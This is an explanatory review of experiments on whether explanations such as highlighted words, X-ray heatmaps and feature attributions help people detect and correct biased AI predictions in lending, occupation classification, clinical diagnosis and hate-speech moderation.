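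The researchers measured each participant's average bid to Black hosts minus the average bid to white hosts, as a share of the client's budget. The median was −0.011 without explanations and −0.023 with them (p = 0.025), or about $2 and $5 less for Black hosts on a $200 budget. The system's bias mattered more. The median was −0.004 with the less biased system and −0.082, or about $16 less, with the more biased one.

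Participants could earn more by bidding less to Black hosts, because the average price among comparable listings was $134.60 for Black hosts and $161.80 for white hosts. An explanation that showed the effect of race was therefore useful for setting bids. In this situation, people may understand an explanation and discriminate more because of it.

Participants then made ten more bids without the system, and neither its bias nor its explanations significantly affected the racial gap in those bids. Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that ten bids with no feedback may have been too few for people to learn the system's pattern. The study's results do not support Goyal and colleagues, who cite it as showing that explanations made later unaided decisions less fair.

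Biased advice can have lasting effects in other tasks. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) ran three experiments with a simulated medical diagnosis, and participants kept making the system's errors after it was gone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* also reports that people became more biased after repeated interaction with biased systems. These findings concern the advice itself, not whether an explanation makes a bias more likely to persist. The only direct evidence on that here is the null result from the room bids.

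### From invented applicants to real lending

Bias was probably easier to spot in the loan experiment than in real lending in one respect, because the gender labels were almost unrelated to anything except repayment and college, so all the proxy information was in one visible entry. In real records, occupation, working hours and spending might each carry a little information about gender, and no single bar would be large enough to attract attention. But an experienced loan officer may know more about the features than a crowd worker who has never heard of the colleges.

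The low stakes could matter in either direction. Nobody got or lost a loan because of a participant's answer, so participants had less reason to think hard about each applicant, but they also had no employer who might object if they overrode the system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some received advice from a system that strongly favoured men, with plus and minus signs showing how gender and other features counted. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as other professionals followed a system that ignored gender and nationality.

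That result makes it harder to attribute the loan findings to participants' inexperience, or to expect much from disclosure alone. It does not show whether explanations made things worse, because everyone who received advice also received explanations. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

Human review improved gender fairness more in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters. On its fairness measure, where higher is fairer, the system's recommendations scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters chose from those recommendations scored 0.791. Recruiters who searched by hand without seeing recommendations scored 0.813, and those who searched by hand after reviewing them scored highest. People in the loan experiment also achieved better parity than the classifier, especially when they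 had no explanation of its predictions or had learned about its bias.

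## Occupation and diagnosis predictions: whether people correct explained bias

The loan records used in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* had invented genders, so the researchers could only estimate which decisions were correct. Two other experiments, one about people's occupations and the other about patients' illnesses, used cases with known answers. With known answers, researchers can tell whether people who override a classifier more often, meaning they decide against its recommendation, do so when the recommendation is wrong.

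### Biographies with highlighted words

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people on Prolific to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer. Recruiters who look for candidates online face a similar task, and a professor whom software labels a teacher may never hear about a suitable job.

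All participants saw a classifier's recommendation for each biography. For two thirds of them, the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier, in blue if they counted towards "professor" and in orange if towards "teacher".

The researchers trained two classifiers on separate vocabularies. One used task-related words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The other used words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "wife", and less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering". They then chose 14 biographies for which both classifiers made the same prediction with about equal confidence, so all participants got the same advice and only the highlighting differed.

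Twelve of the 14 recommendations matched the stereotype that men are professors and women are teachers. Six of the 12 were correct. The other six mislabelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. For the last two recommendations, the researchers included a woman correctly labelled a professor and a man correctly labelled a teacher, so that participants would not think the classifier simply sorted people by gender.

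Group bias here means the gap in error rate between women and men, calculated separately for professors and teachers. On the 12 stereotypical recommendations, both gaps are as large as possible, because the classifier is wrong about every woman professor and man teacher but right about every man professor and woman teacher.

### More overrides, but no more accurate

After judging all the biographies, participants rated the classifier's fairness from 1 to 5. The average was 3.53 with task-related highlights and 2.54 with gendered ones. People who saw gendered highlights also overrode more recommendations. In a 2023 version of the paper, Schoeffer and colleagues separate correct overrides from mistaken ones. The table gives the numbers per 100 recommendations, and they add up only if they cover the 12 stereotypical recommendations, so 50 of every 100 recommendations were mistaken.

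| Per 100 recommendations | No highlights | Task-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 25.0 | 23.0 | 25.7 |
| Mistaken overrides | 15.5 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| All overrides | 40.4 | 39.0 | 43.5 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 62% | 59% | 59% |
| Correct final decisions | 59.5 | 56.9 | 58.0 |

People who saw gendered highlights overrode 4.5 more recommendations per 100 than people who saw task-related ones (p = 0.005), but the share of overrides that were correct was the same. Compared with people who saw no highlights, those who saw gendered highlights made 0.7 more correct overrides and 2.3 more mistaken ones. The differences in final accuracy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.26).

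Participants had some ability to spot mistakes. When they overrode these recommendations, they were right about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from overriding at random. But they did at least as well without any highlights.

The highlights could not have helped much, because they looked similar on correct and mistaken recommendations. Suppose the word "she" is highlighted in orange in a woman's biography, and the classifier recommends "teacher". The reader learns that the classifier relied on her gender, which is a good reason to distrust the recommendation. But half of the women in this position were teachers. To find out whether this woman is one, the reader has to read the rest of the biography, as someone without highlights would.

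People who gave the classifier the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% among those who gave it the highest. The ratio of correct to mistaken overrides did not depend on the rating. People rated fairness after making their decisions, so some may have called the classifier unfair because they had already disagreed with it often.

Indiscriminate overriding would do more harm with a more accurate classifier. With gendered highlights, people overrode about 51% of the mistaken recommendations and 36% of the correct ones. At those rates, with a classifier that was right 90% of the time, they would make about 5 correct overrides and 32 mistaken ones per 100 recommendations. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers left out biographies that were easy to classify, and people would be less likely to override an obviously correct recommendation.

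### What overriding does to the gap

More overriding does not necessarily narrow a gap between groups. Suppose a classifier assesses 100 women professors and 100 men professors, and wrongly labels 30 of the women and 10 of the men as teachers. A recruiter then overrides 20 of its recommendations. The result depends on which 20:

| Recommendations overridden | Women misclassified | Men misclassified | Gap |
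|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 20 points |
| 20 mistaken ones about women | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| 10 mistaken ones about women, 10 about men | 20 | 0 | 20 points |
| 20 correct ones about women | 50 | 10 | 40 points |
| 20 correct ones about men | 30 | 30 | 0 points |

A recruiter who corrects ten mistakes about men and ten about women improves decisions for both groups but leaves the gap between them unchanged. The recruiter could also close the gap by wrongly overriding 20 recommendations about men, but this would not help any women.

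Participants' actual error rates on the stereotypical recommendations show a mixture of these effects:

| Error in the final decision | No highlights | Task-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Men professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Gap among professors | 19.3 points | 24.1 points | 9.7 points |
| Men teachers called professors | 58.9% | 67.0% | 60.4% |
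| Women teachers called professors | 39.9% | 47.1% | 44.2% |
| Gap among teachers | 19.0 points | 19.9 points | 16.2 points |

Gendered highlights halved the gap among professors, compared with no highlights. About half of the reduction came from fewer errors about women and half from more errors about men, though the evidence for each change is weak (p = 0.083 for women and 0.078 for men). Schoeffer and colleagues describe the result as a shift in the types of error, because participants did not get better at recognising mistaken recommendations.

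The choice of biographies also meant that any override narrowed one of the two gaps, whether or not it was correct, because all 12 recommendations matched the stereotype. The average of the two gaps is 100 minus twice the percentage of recommendations overridden, which gives 100 − 2 × 43.5 = 13 points with gendered highlights and about 19 without highlights. Someone who tossed a coin for each biography would, on average, have no gap. Real classifiers also make recommendations that go against the stereotype, and overriding those could widen the gap.

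Some of the overrides may have had little to do with gender. Participants seemed more willing to change "teacher" to "professor" than the reverse, even when the person was a man. Since the classifier mostly recommended "teacher" for women, this habit would help women professors whether or not participants had noticed bias. But the evidence that participants did the same for men comes from comparing only two biographies.

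### Why task-related words can be reassuring

People rated the classifier as much fairer when the highlighted words were task-related, although its recommendations were identical. The explanations therefore changed the ratings without any change in how the classifier treated the women and men in the biographies.

These reasons also affected some of their decisions. When the classifier mislabelled a male teacher as a professor, people who saw task-related highlights corrected it 33.0% of the time, compared with 41.1% for people who saw no highlights (p = 0.011). They were also more likely to change a woman's correct label from teacher to professor (p = 0.013), so they did not defer to the classifier more in every case. The total number of overrides hardly changed, but the gap among professors grew from 19.3 to 24.1 points.

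A word like "research" could be a proxy for gender, like the colleges in the loan experiment, even though it seems a good reason to predict that someone is a professor. This could happen if male professors write more about their research and female professors write more about their students. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which gender gaps in occupation predictions persisted without pronouns or other explicit signs of gender.

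The classifier labelled six of the seven women as teachers and six of the seven men as professors. A participant who counted these labels could have noticed a warning sign, that the classifier treated the two groups very differently, but not which recommendations were wrong. The experiment does not establish that the two classifiers were equally biased in general, because the researchers selected biographies on which the two agreed.

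Each participant also saw only one type of highlighting. A real classifier might use gendered words in one biography, task-related words in the next and a mixture in a third. Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently to such variation.

### Diagnoses from a deliberately biased model

Hospital clinicians might be expected to do better, since they can check a classifier against their professional knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each description included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged the likelihood of three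 possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

The clinicians diagnosed the first two patients without help, which gave a baseline for their accuracy. For the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Three of these patients came with standard predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations, which coloured the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model. According to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, a heatmap appeared whenever a score was 50 or higher.

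The trial registration, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, each biased for one diagnosis and giving standard predictions for the other two. Each clinician saw only one of these biased models.

| Diagnosis | The biased model gives a high score whenever | Does the bias concern a group of people? |
|---|---|---|
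| Pneumonia | The patient is 80 or older | Yes, older patients |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index is 30 or more | Yes, patients with obesity |
| COPD | The X-ray has a particular processing filter | No |

The first two are group biases, although neither concerns race or sex. The filter is a property of the image and could affect any patient. It might become a group bias if, for example, only hospitals in poorer areas used it, but the experiment did not link it to any group. The main results combine all three models, so they do not show whether heatmaps worked better for one kind of bias than another. They also measure clinicians' overall accuracy, not the error-rate gap between groups of patients.

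Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. A confidence interval is a range of true values that would fit the data reasonably well. The other results were:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model without heatmaps, against baseline | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps, against baseline | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
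| Biased model without heatmaps, against baseline | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps, against baseline | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |
| Biased model, heatmaps against no heatmaps | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.2 |

The biased predictions clearly made clinicians less accurate, and it is unclear whether heatmaps helped. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the last interval is also compatible with a useful partial effect. It ranges from heatmaps making the loss somewhat worse to their recovering 7.2 of the 11.3 lost points, or nearly two thirds. A full recovery is very unlikely given the data.

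Because the biased models gave high scores to everyone with the relevant characteristic, they tended to diagnose diseases that patients did not have. The Hospitalist reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from a fall in specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom clinicians correctly judge not to have it. Live Science reports that the accuracy of treatment choices also fell, from 70.3% without a model to 55.1% with a biased one.

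### What the clinicians could see, and what they knew

To make the biased pneumonia model, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, while the standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted the lung. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions.

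Many clinicians may not have known to look for bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of those surveyed were unaware that a model could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used decision-support tools before. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers also suggested that clinicians might need training with the explanations, or that written explanations might work better than images. The sample included no radiologists, who have more experience with X-rays but would not usually make the treatment decisions.

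A heatmap also requires more interpretation than a highlighted word. It shows which parts of the image the model used, but not what it detected there. Colour on the ribs and spine doesn't show that the score is high because the patient is old. The clinician has to realise that the model is using the bones, that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and that the score is therefore worthless. To identify a bias against older patients in particular, the clinician would also have to compare several patients of different ages.

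But clinicians could have avoided the error without identifying the group bias. They only had to see that the model based this patient's score on the wrong part of the X-ray, ignore the score, and make the diagnosis unaided. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%, so on average this would have recovered all the lost accuracy.

The people judging biographies, by contrast, could easily understand the gendered words, and their fairness ratings suggest that they objected to them. But they had difficulty deciding how to respond. Nobody in that experiment judged biographies without recommendations, so it is unknown whether ignoring the classifier would have made participants more accurate.

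The clinicians' accuracy alone does not show whether they noticed the problem. Some may have noticed it and still given the score too much weight. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier work by Gaube and co-authors in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

Task difficulty probably mattered in both experiments. Acute respiratory failure is hard to diagnose, and Schoeffer and colleagues had removed the easiest biographies. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. If this pattern is general, explanations help least with hard decisions, where people most need advice.

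### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No direct replication of either experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026. Newer medical studies have tested whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, but the errors in that advice were generally not concentrated in one group of patients. These studies can therefore test the finding about reliance better than the finding about group bias.

Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation types studied. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with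 AI predictions, and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not significant. Since the predictions improved accuracy overall, the experiment is mainly evidence about how neurosurgeons respond to good advice.

A clinician study covered in the 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* provides the clearest contrary result. Its researchers varied whether the recommendations were correct, and explanations improved performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, which did not improve in the occupation experiment. However, the review also lists the study among three in which reliance was sometimes associated with overreliance, automation bias (following a machine too readily) or confirmation bias. The combined score could also have improved mostly because clinicians accepted more correct recommendations, which would not help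 them correct a biased model's mistakes.

The type of explanation and the reader's experience may account for some of the disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* summarises two studies. Prinster and co-authors found that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to advice with local explanations based on features than with global ones based on typical examples. Gaube and co-authors found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. Greater receptivity is useful when the advice is good, but it would have led to more errors with the deliberately biased models.

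Outside medicine, the recruiters in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* produced fairer shortlists. This is encouraging for human oversight, but it does not by itself show that the recruiters correctly identified the system's mistakes.

Another approach is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, so that clinicians don't have to recognise them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and similar patients. When the model's diagnoses were wrong, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 50% if they saw them (95% confidence interval 36% to 65%), compared with 62% without AI (47% to 75%). The drop was clear in an analysis that allowed for differences between clinicians and between patients (p < 0.001), although the intervals overlap. This supports the earlier finding that wrong predictions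 mislead clinicians, but the study did not test explanations or group bias.

Clinicians in the other half of the 2025 study saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its mistaken predictions. This partly restored their accuracy, but they left real conditions untreated more often than they had without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it was not. The undertreatment was worst among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. The researchers decided which predictions to hide by using the patients' known diagnoses, which a hospital would not have.

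## Hate-speech classifiers: finding biased predictions and choosing fair models

People who read an explanation can miss the bias in it, or notice the bias and still respond badly. A program could help by scanning attributions and passing suspicious predictions to a reviewer. Wang and colleagues tested this in their hate-speech study. The better attribution methods identified biased predictions by a single model, but none reliably identified the fairest of several models.

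### The comments, models and methods

The researchers used two collections of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. They chose comments that mention a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, because a slur is a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

Two of the five classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, were encoder models, which turn a text into numbers that a final layer uses to predict a label. The researchers trained these on comments from the same collections. The other three, Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, were decoder models, which generate text as a chatbot does. The researchers simply asked these whether each comment was toxic. All five are small by the standards of late 2026. On the comments about race in Civil Comments, BERT's overall accuracy was 78.4% and Qwen3-4B's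 was 69.6%.

The study compared 16 variants of 11 attribution methods, most from a few families. Occlusion masks one word at a time and records how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. Attention methods use the weights with which the model combines information from different words. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by masking many combinations of words.

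### Two scores for one comment

Take the invented comment "That woman ruined her team again", and suppose a classifier gives it a 0.62 probability of being toxic. Occlusion might produce these attributions:

| That | woman | ruined | her | team | again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | +0.12 | +0.25 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The reliance score is the attribution with the largest absolute value among the group words. The group words here are "woman" and "her", so the score is 0.12. "Ruined" matters more to the prediction, but it does not name a group.

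To measure individual unfairness, the researchers would run the classifier again on "That man ruined his team again". If the probability is 0.51, the individual unfairness is 0.62 − 0.51 = 0.11. The classifier labels both versions toxic, so a prediction can be individually unfair even if the label stays the same.

### Flagging predictions by one model

If attributions reveal bias, predictions with high reliance should also have high individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two scores separately for each group and predicted label, then averaged the results without their signs. For comments about race in Civil Comments, some of the averages were:

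| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, combined by L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, combined by mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The choice of method matters a great deal. KernelSHAP, a version of one of the two dominant methods, was nearly useless for Qwen3-4B. The two gradient rows start from the same calculation, which gives many numbers for each word, but they combine those numbers differently. Taking the mean lets positive and negative numbers cancel, so +0.3 and −0.3 give zero, while their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 0.42.

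A fidelity test would not have identified the most useful methods for finding bias. To test fidelity, the researchers measured how far the output fell when they masked the words with the highest attributions. For BERT, occlusion without signs did very badly on this test but was the best at finding bias. One reason is that fidelity tests cover every word in a comment, whereas finding bias depends only on the group words.

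The clearest result comes from Qwen3-4B's 4,000 predictions about race. The researchers flagged the half with the highest reliance, as measured by the L2 gradient method. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the total unfairness.

A reviewer could therefore ignore half of the predictions at little risk, but would still have 2,000 to check. Most of those probably have little wrong with them, since with an average shift of 5.02 points, at most one in ten could have shifted by 50 points or more. The correlation of 0.32 suggests that reliance is only a rough guide to which predictions are worst.

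It is less clear why a reviewer would need the attributions. Anyone with a list of group words can swap them and measure individual unfairness directly, which for race takes one extra run of the classifier per comment. Occlusion needs a run for every word and took 4.2 seconds per comment for Qwen3-4B on a powerful graphics processor, while the gradient method took 0.24 seconds.

Attributions may be more useful when swapping words produces an odd sentence. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of "Christians go to church", whose natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Replacing only the first word gives "Jews go to church", which few people would write.

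Garg and colleagues also point out that swapping the group named in a comment should sometimes change the prediction. "That's so gay" is more likely to be an insult than "That's so straight". They trained a classifier to give nearly the same output whichever group a comment named, then examined 83 toxic comments that their original classifier had caught but the new one missed. One of the researchers judged that the swap should have affected the prediction in 27 of them. Leaving out slurs, as Wang and colleagues did, removes some such cases but probably not all.

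### Asking a language model to find the bias

Another option is to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether racial stereotypes or bias had influenced its own answers, then asked GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the same question about those answers. In a second test, each model listed the five words that had most influenced the answer, and the researchers flagged the prediction if any of the five was a group word. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

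| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, rest | Share of all unfairness flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 gradient, top half | 50% | 5.02 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 2% | 0.07 | 2.59 | under 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 52% | 3.55 | 1.49 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, yes or no | 10% | 4.42 | 2.35 | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 54% | 3.33 | 1.65 | 70% |

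Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no answers did worse than random flagging would have, because the few predictions it flagged were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but flagging a tenth of the predictions at random would already have caught about 10% of the unfairness. Listing words worked better for both models, but still much worse than the gradient method.

The yes-or-no comparison is slightly unfair to the language models because the question was about stereotypes and bias, while the score measures any change in probability after a swap. A model might reasonably answer "no" about a prediction that shifted by three points.

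Other language models have made the opposite mistake. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, found that Llama2-7B-Chat labelled over 90% of unbiased content as biased. Newer models may give more consistent verdicts. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four models whether 3,822 texts supported a possibly stereotyped conclusion about one of two people, then added typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, Llama-3.1-8B changed 12.3% of its verdicts and GPT-5.4 changed 2.1%. Across the four models, neutral verdicts were more likely to become biased than biased verdicts were to become neutral.

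Consistent judgments can still be wrong, and Ryu and colleagues' models judged texts rather than a classifier's predictions. But their results are a reason to repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison using a stronger model before ruling the approach out.

### Choosing the fairest of several models

A developer often has several versions of a classifier and wants to use the fairest. Wang and colleagues had seven versions of each encoder model: the original and six they trained with techniques for reducing bias. For each decoder model, they had four versions of the prompt, including one with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

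They ranked the versions by average reliance on a validation set, which is a set of comments set aside for choosing between models. It had 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion. They then checked the ranking against average individual unfairness on separate test comments. For comparison, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness measured directly on the validation set.

No attribution method consistently matched the direct measurement. Some did well in particular cases, such as the L2 gradient method for race and religion in BERT, but a developer could not know in advance which method to trust. For the decoder models, direct measurement ranked the versions in exactly the right order. Because it also often takes less computation, the researchers advise against using attributions to choose a model.

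This seems to conflict with the success at flagging predictions, but the two tasks are different. Suppose two versions of a classifier have these scores for the same two comments:

| | Reliance | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, first comment | 0.10 | 2 points |
| Version 1, second comment | 0.40 | 8 points |
| Version 2, first comment | 0.30 | 1 point |
| Version 2, second comment | 0.60 | 4 points |

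Within each version, the comment with higher reliance also has higher unfairness, so reliance correctly flags the less fair prediction. But version 2 has higher average reliance than version 1 (0.45 against 0.25) and lower average unfairness (2.5 points against 5). A developer who chose the version with lower average reliance would therefore pick the less fair one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias change how a model produces attributions, which makes the scores hard to compare between versions of the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) supports this idea, reporting that attribution methods tend to favour particular words or positions in a text, and that these preferences can depend on the type of model and even on the random seed that sets the starting point for training.

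### Group gaps were harder to predict

The rankings so far concern individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues also tried to use the difference between groups in average reliance to predict which versions would have the smallest group gaps in accuracy, false positives (harmless comments that the classifier calls toxic) and false negatives (toxic comments that it misses). In a footnote, they report that neither this difference nor the group gaps on the validation set predicted the gaps on the test set better than chance.

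The failure of the validation gaps suggests that the sample was too small. Suppose 250 of the 500 validation comments are about each race, 50 of each 250 are toxic, and the classifier misses half of the toxic ones. The measured gap in false negatives then has a standard error of about 10 percentage points (√(2 × 0.25/50) = 0.10). On the test set, five of the seven BERT versions had gaps between 10 and 12 points, so 500 comments were too few to rank them. A much larger labelled sample might be enough, but the study did not test this.

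A classifier can also have higher individual unfairness for one attribute but a larger accuracy gap between groups for another. BERT's average individual unfairness was higher for race (3.17 points) than for religion (1.27 points), but its accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the two races. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest accuracy was somewhere between 14 and 18 points, even though BERT's overall accuracy was higher on the comments about religion, at 85.9%.

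Like the bank classifier that used only income, a hate-speech classifier can have a group gap without using any group words. Suppose it recognises only open insults, which appear in 80 of 100 toxic comments about group A but only 50 of 100 about group B. It misses 20% of the toxic comments about group A and 50% of those about group B, yet its individual unfairness and its reliance on group words are both zero.

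A classifier can also show high individual unfairness without a gap between groups, because individual unfairness ignores the direction of a change. If naming Black people instead of white people raises the predicted probability by ten points in half of the comments and lowers it by ten in the other half, average individual unfairness is ten points, but the changes may cancel out across the group and leave no gap.

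Three experiments show that making a classifier less sensitive to swaps can widen a gap between groups. Wang and colleagues added copies of the training comments with the group words swapped. Garg and colleagues replaced every listed group word with the same neutral marker. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a blond-hair classifier to give the same answer after software changed the apparent sex of the person in a photograph.

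| Experiment | Effect of a swap, before and after | Group gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, race, BERT | 3.2 → 0.5 points | False negatives: 10.0 → 18.5 points |
| Garg and colleagues, 35 group words | 14.0 → 0 points | False negatives: 8.2 → 11.4 points |
| Jung and colleagues, sex | 10.3% → 2.5% of answers change | Largest error-rate gap: 47.1 → 51.0 points |

However, Wang and colleagues' technique narrowed the gap in false negatives for gender and religion, and Garg and colleagues' roughly halved the gap in false positives. Jung and colleagues note that earlier studies of tabular data had found that fairness under swaps could also improve group fairness. They think photographs differ because the edits leave unchanged some features that correlate with sex, such as hair length. In comments, the equivalent features are words that tend to appear alongside a group's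 name.

### People reading the same explanations

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report a small study of whether the attributions help people find bias. Six annotators judged 48 comments about race, half with predictions by BERT and half with predictions by Qwen3-4B. They saw three explanations for each comment. Some explanations showed whether each word counted for or against the prediction, while others showed only how strongly it counted. The annotators rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the measured individual unfairness.

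| Explanation | Correlation with measured unfairness | Interpretability rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, strength only | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention (strength only) | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, with direction | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP (with direction) | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Input × gradient, strength only | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Input × gradient, with direction | −0.08 | 2.4 |

People found the explanations from one gradient method the easiest to interpret, but these were among the least helpful for finding bias. The same method had worked well for automatic flagging, so a method that suits automatic flagging may not help people find bias. Four of the six annotators said that explanations without direction helped them more.

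The study is small, so these results are only hints. If each comment counts once, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.64, which includes most of the other correlations. The annotators also never rated bias without seeing an explanation, so some of the correlation could come from the comments themselves, if people can guess which ones a classifier is likely to treat unfairly.

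### Models trained to rely less on group words

Developers can also use attributions to reduce bias during training. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = classification loss + α × average reliance on group words

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The researchers chose α by balancing accuracy against a measure of fairness on validation data. The penalty worked well, especially for false negatives. With one gradient method, the gap between races in BERT's false negatives fell from 8.9 to 2.1 points, while overall accuracy fell from 79.0% to 78.0%.

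Training might lower the attributions without removing the bias, so that they no longer reveal it. To check, the researchers repeated the flagging test on versions of BERT that they had trained in this way to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most of the L2 gradient methods still worked about as well as before. Attention methods became much worse, particularly when the training had also used attention. It would therefore be better for an auditor to avoid the kind of attribution that the developer used in training.

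These models came from an honest attempt to make a classifier fairer. A developer who wanted to hide bias could train a model specifically to evade the auditor's method, which would be a harder test of that method.

### The need for a list of group words

Both the reliance score and the individual unfairness score require a list of words that name groups. To test the effect of an incomplete list, Wang and colleagues calculated reliance on gender using only "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured unfairness with the full list of 222 words for each gender. The shorter list worked almost as well. This suggests that missing synonyms may not matter much, although pronouns are so common that they may stand in for many of the other words.

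Incomplete word lists were a bigger problem when Garg and colleagues tried to remove bias. Replacing 35 group words with a neutral marker eliminated the effect of swapping those words, but the average effect of swapping words left off the list fell only from 9.1 to 9.0 points.

Words that don't explicitly mention a group can also indicate who belongs to it. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked language models to predict whether loan applicants were bad credit risks. Describing an applicant to Llama3.1-8B as female instead of male lowered the average predicted risk by only 0.7 points. Using a name held almost only by women instead of one held almost only by men lowered it by 4.3 points. This difference shrank to 1.3 points when the study included slightly less one-sided names, and one of the four models responded more to the explicit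 description than to the names. Still, an auditor who swapped only the words "female" and "male" could have underestimated the bias in Llama3.1-8B.

Names could be added to a list of group words, but dialect is much harder to capture in a list. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research by Sap and co-authors in which hate-speech models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the widely used model toxic-bert gave text in this dialect toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in standard American English. A comment in the dialect may not mention race, so it might contain no group word to score or swap.

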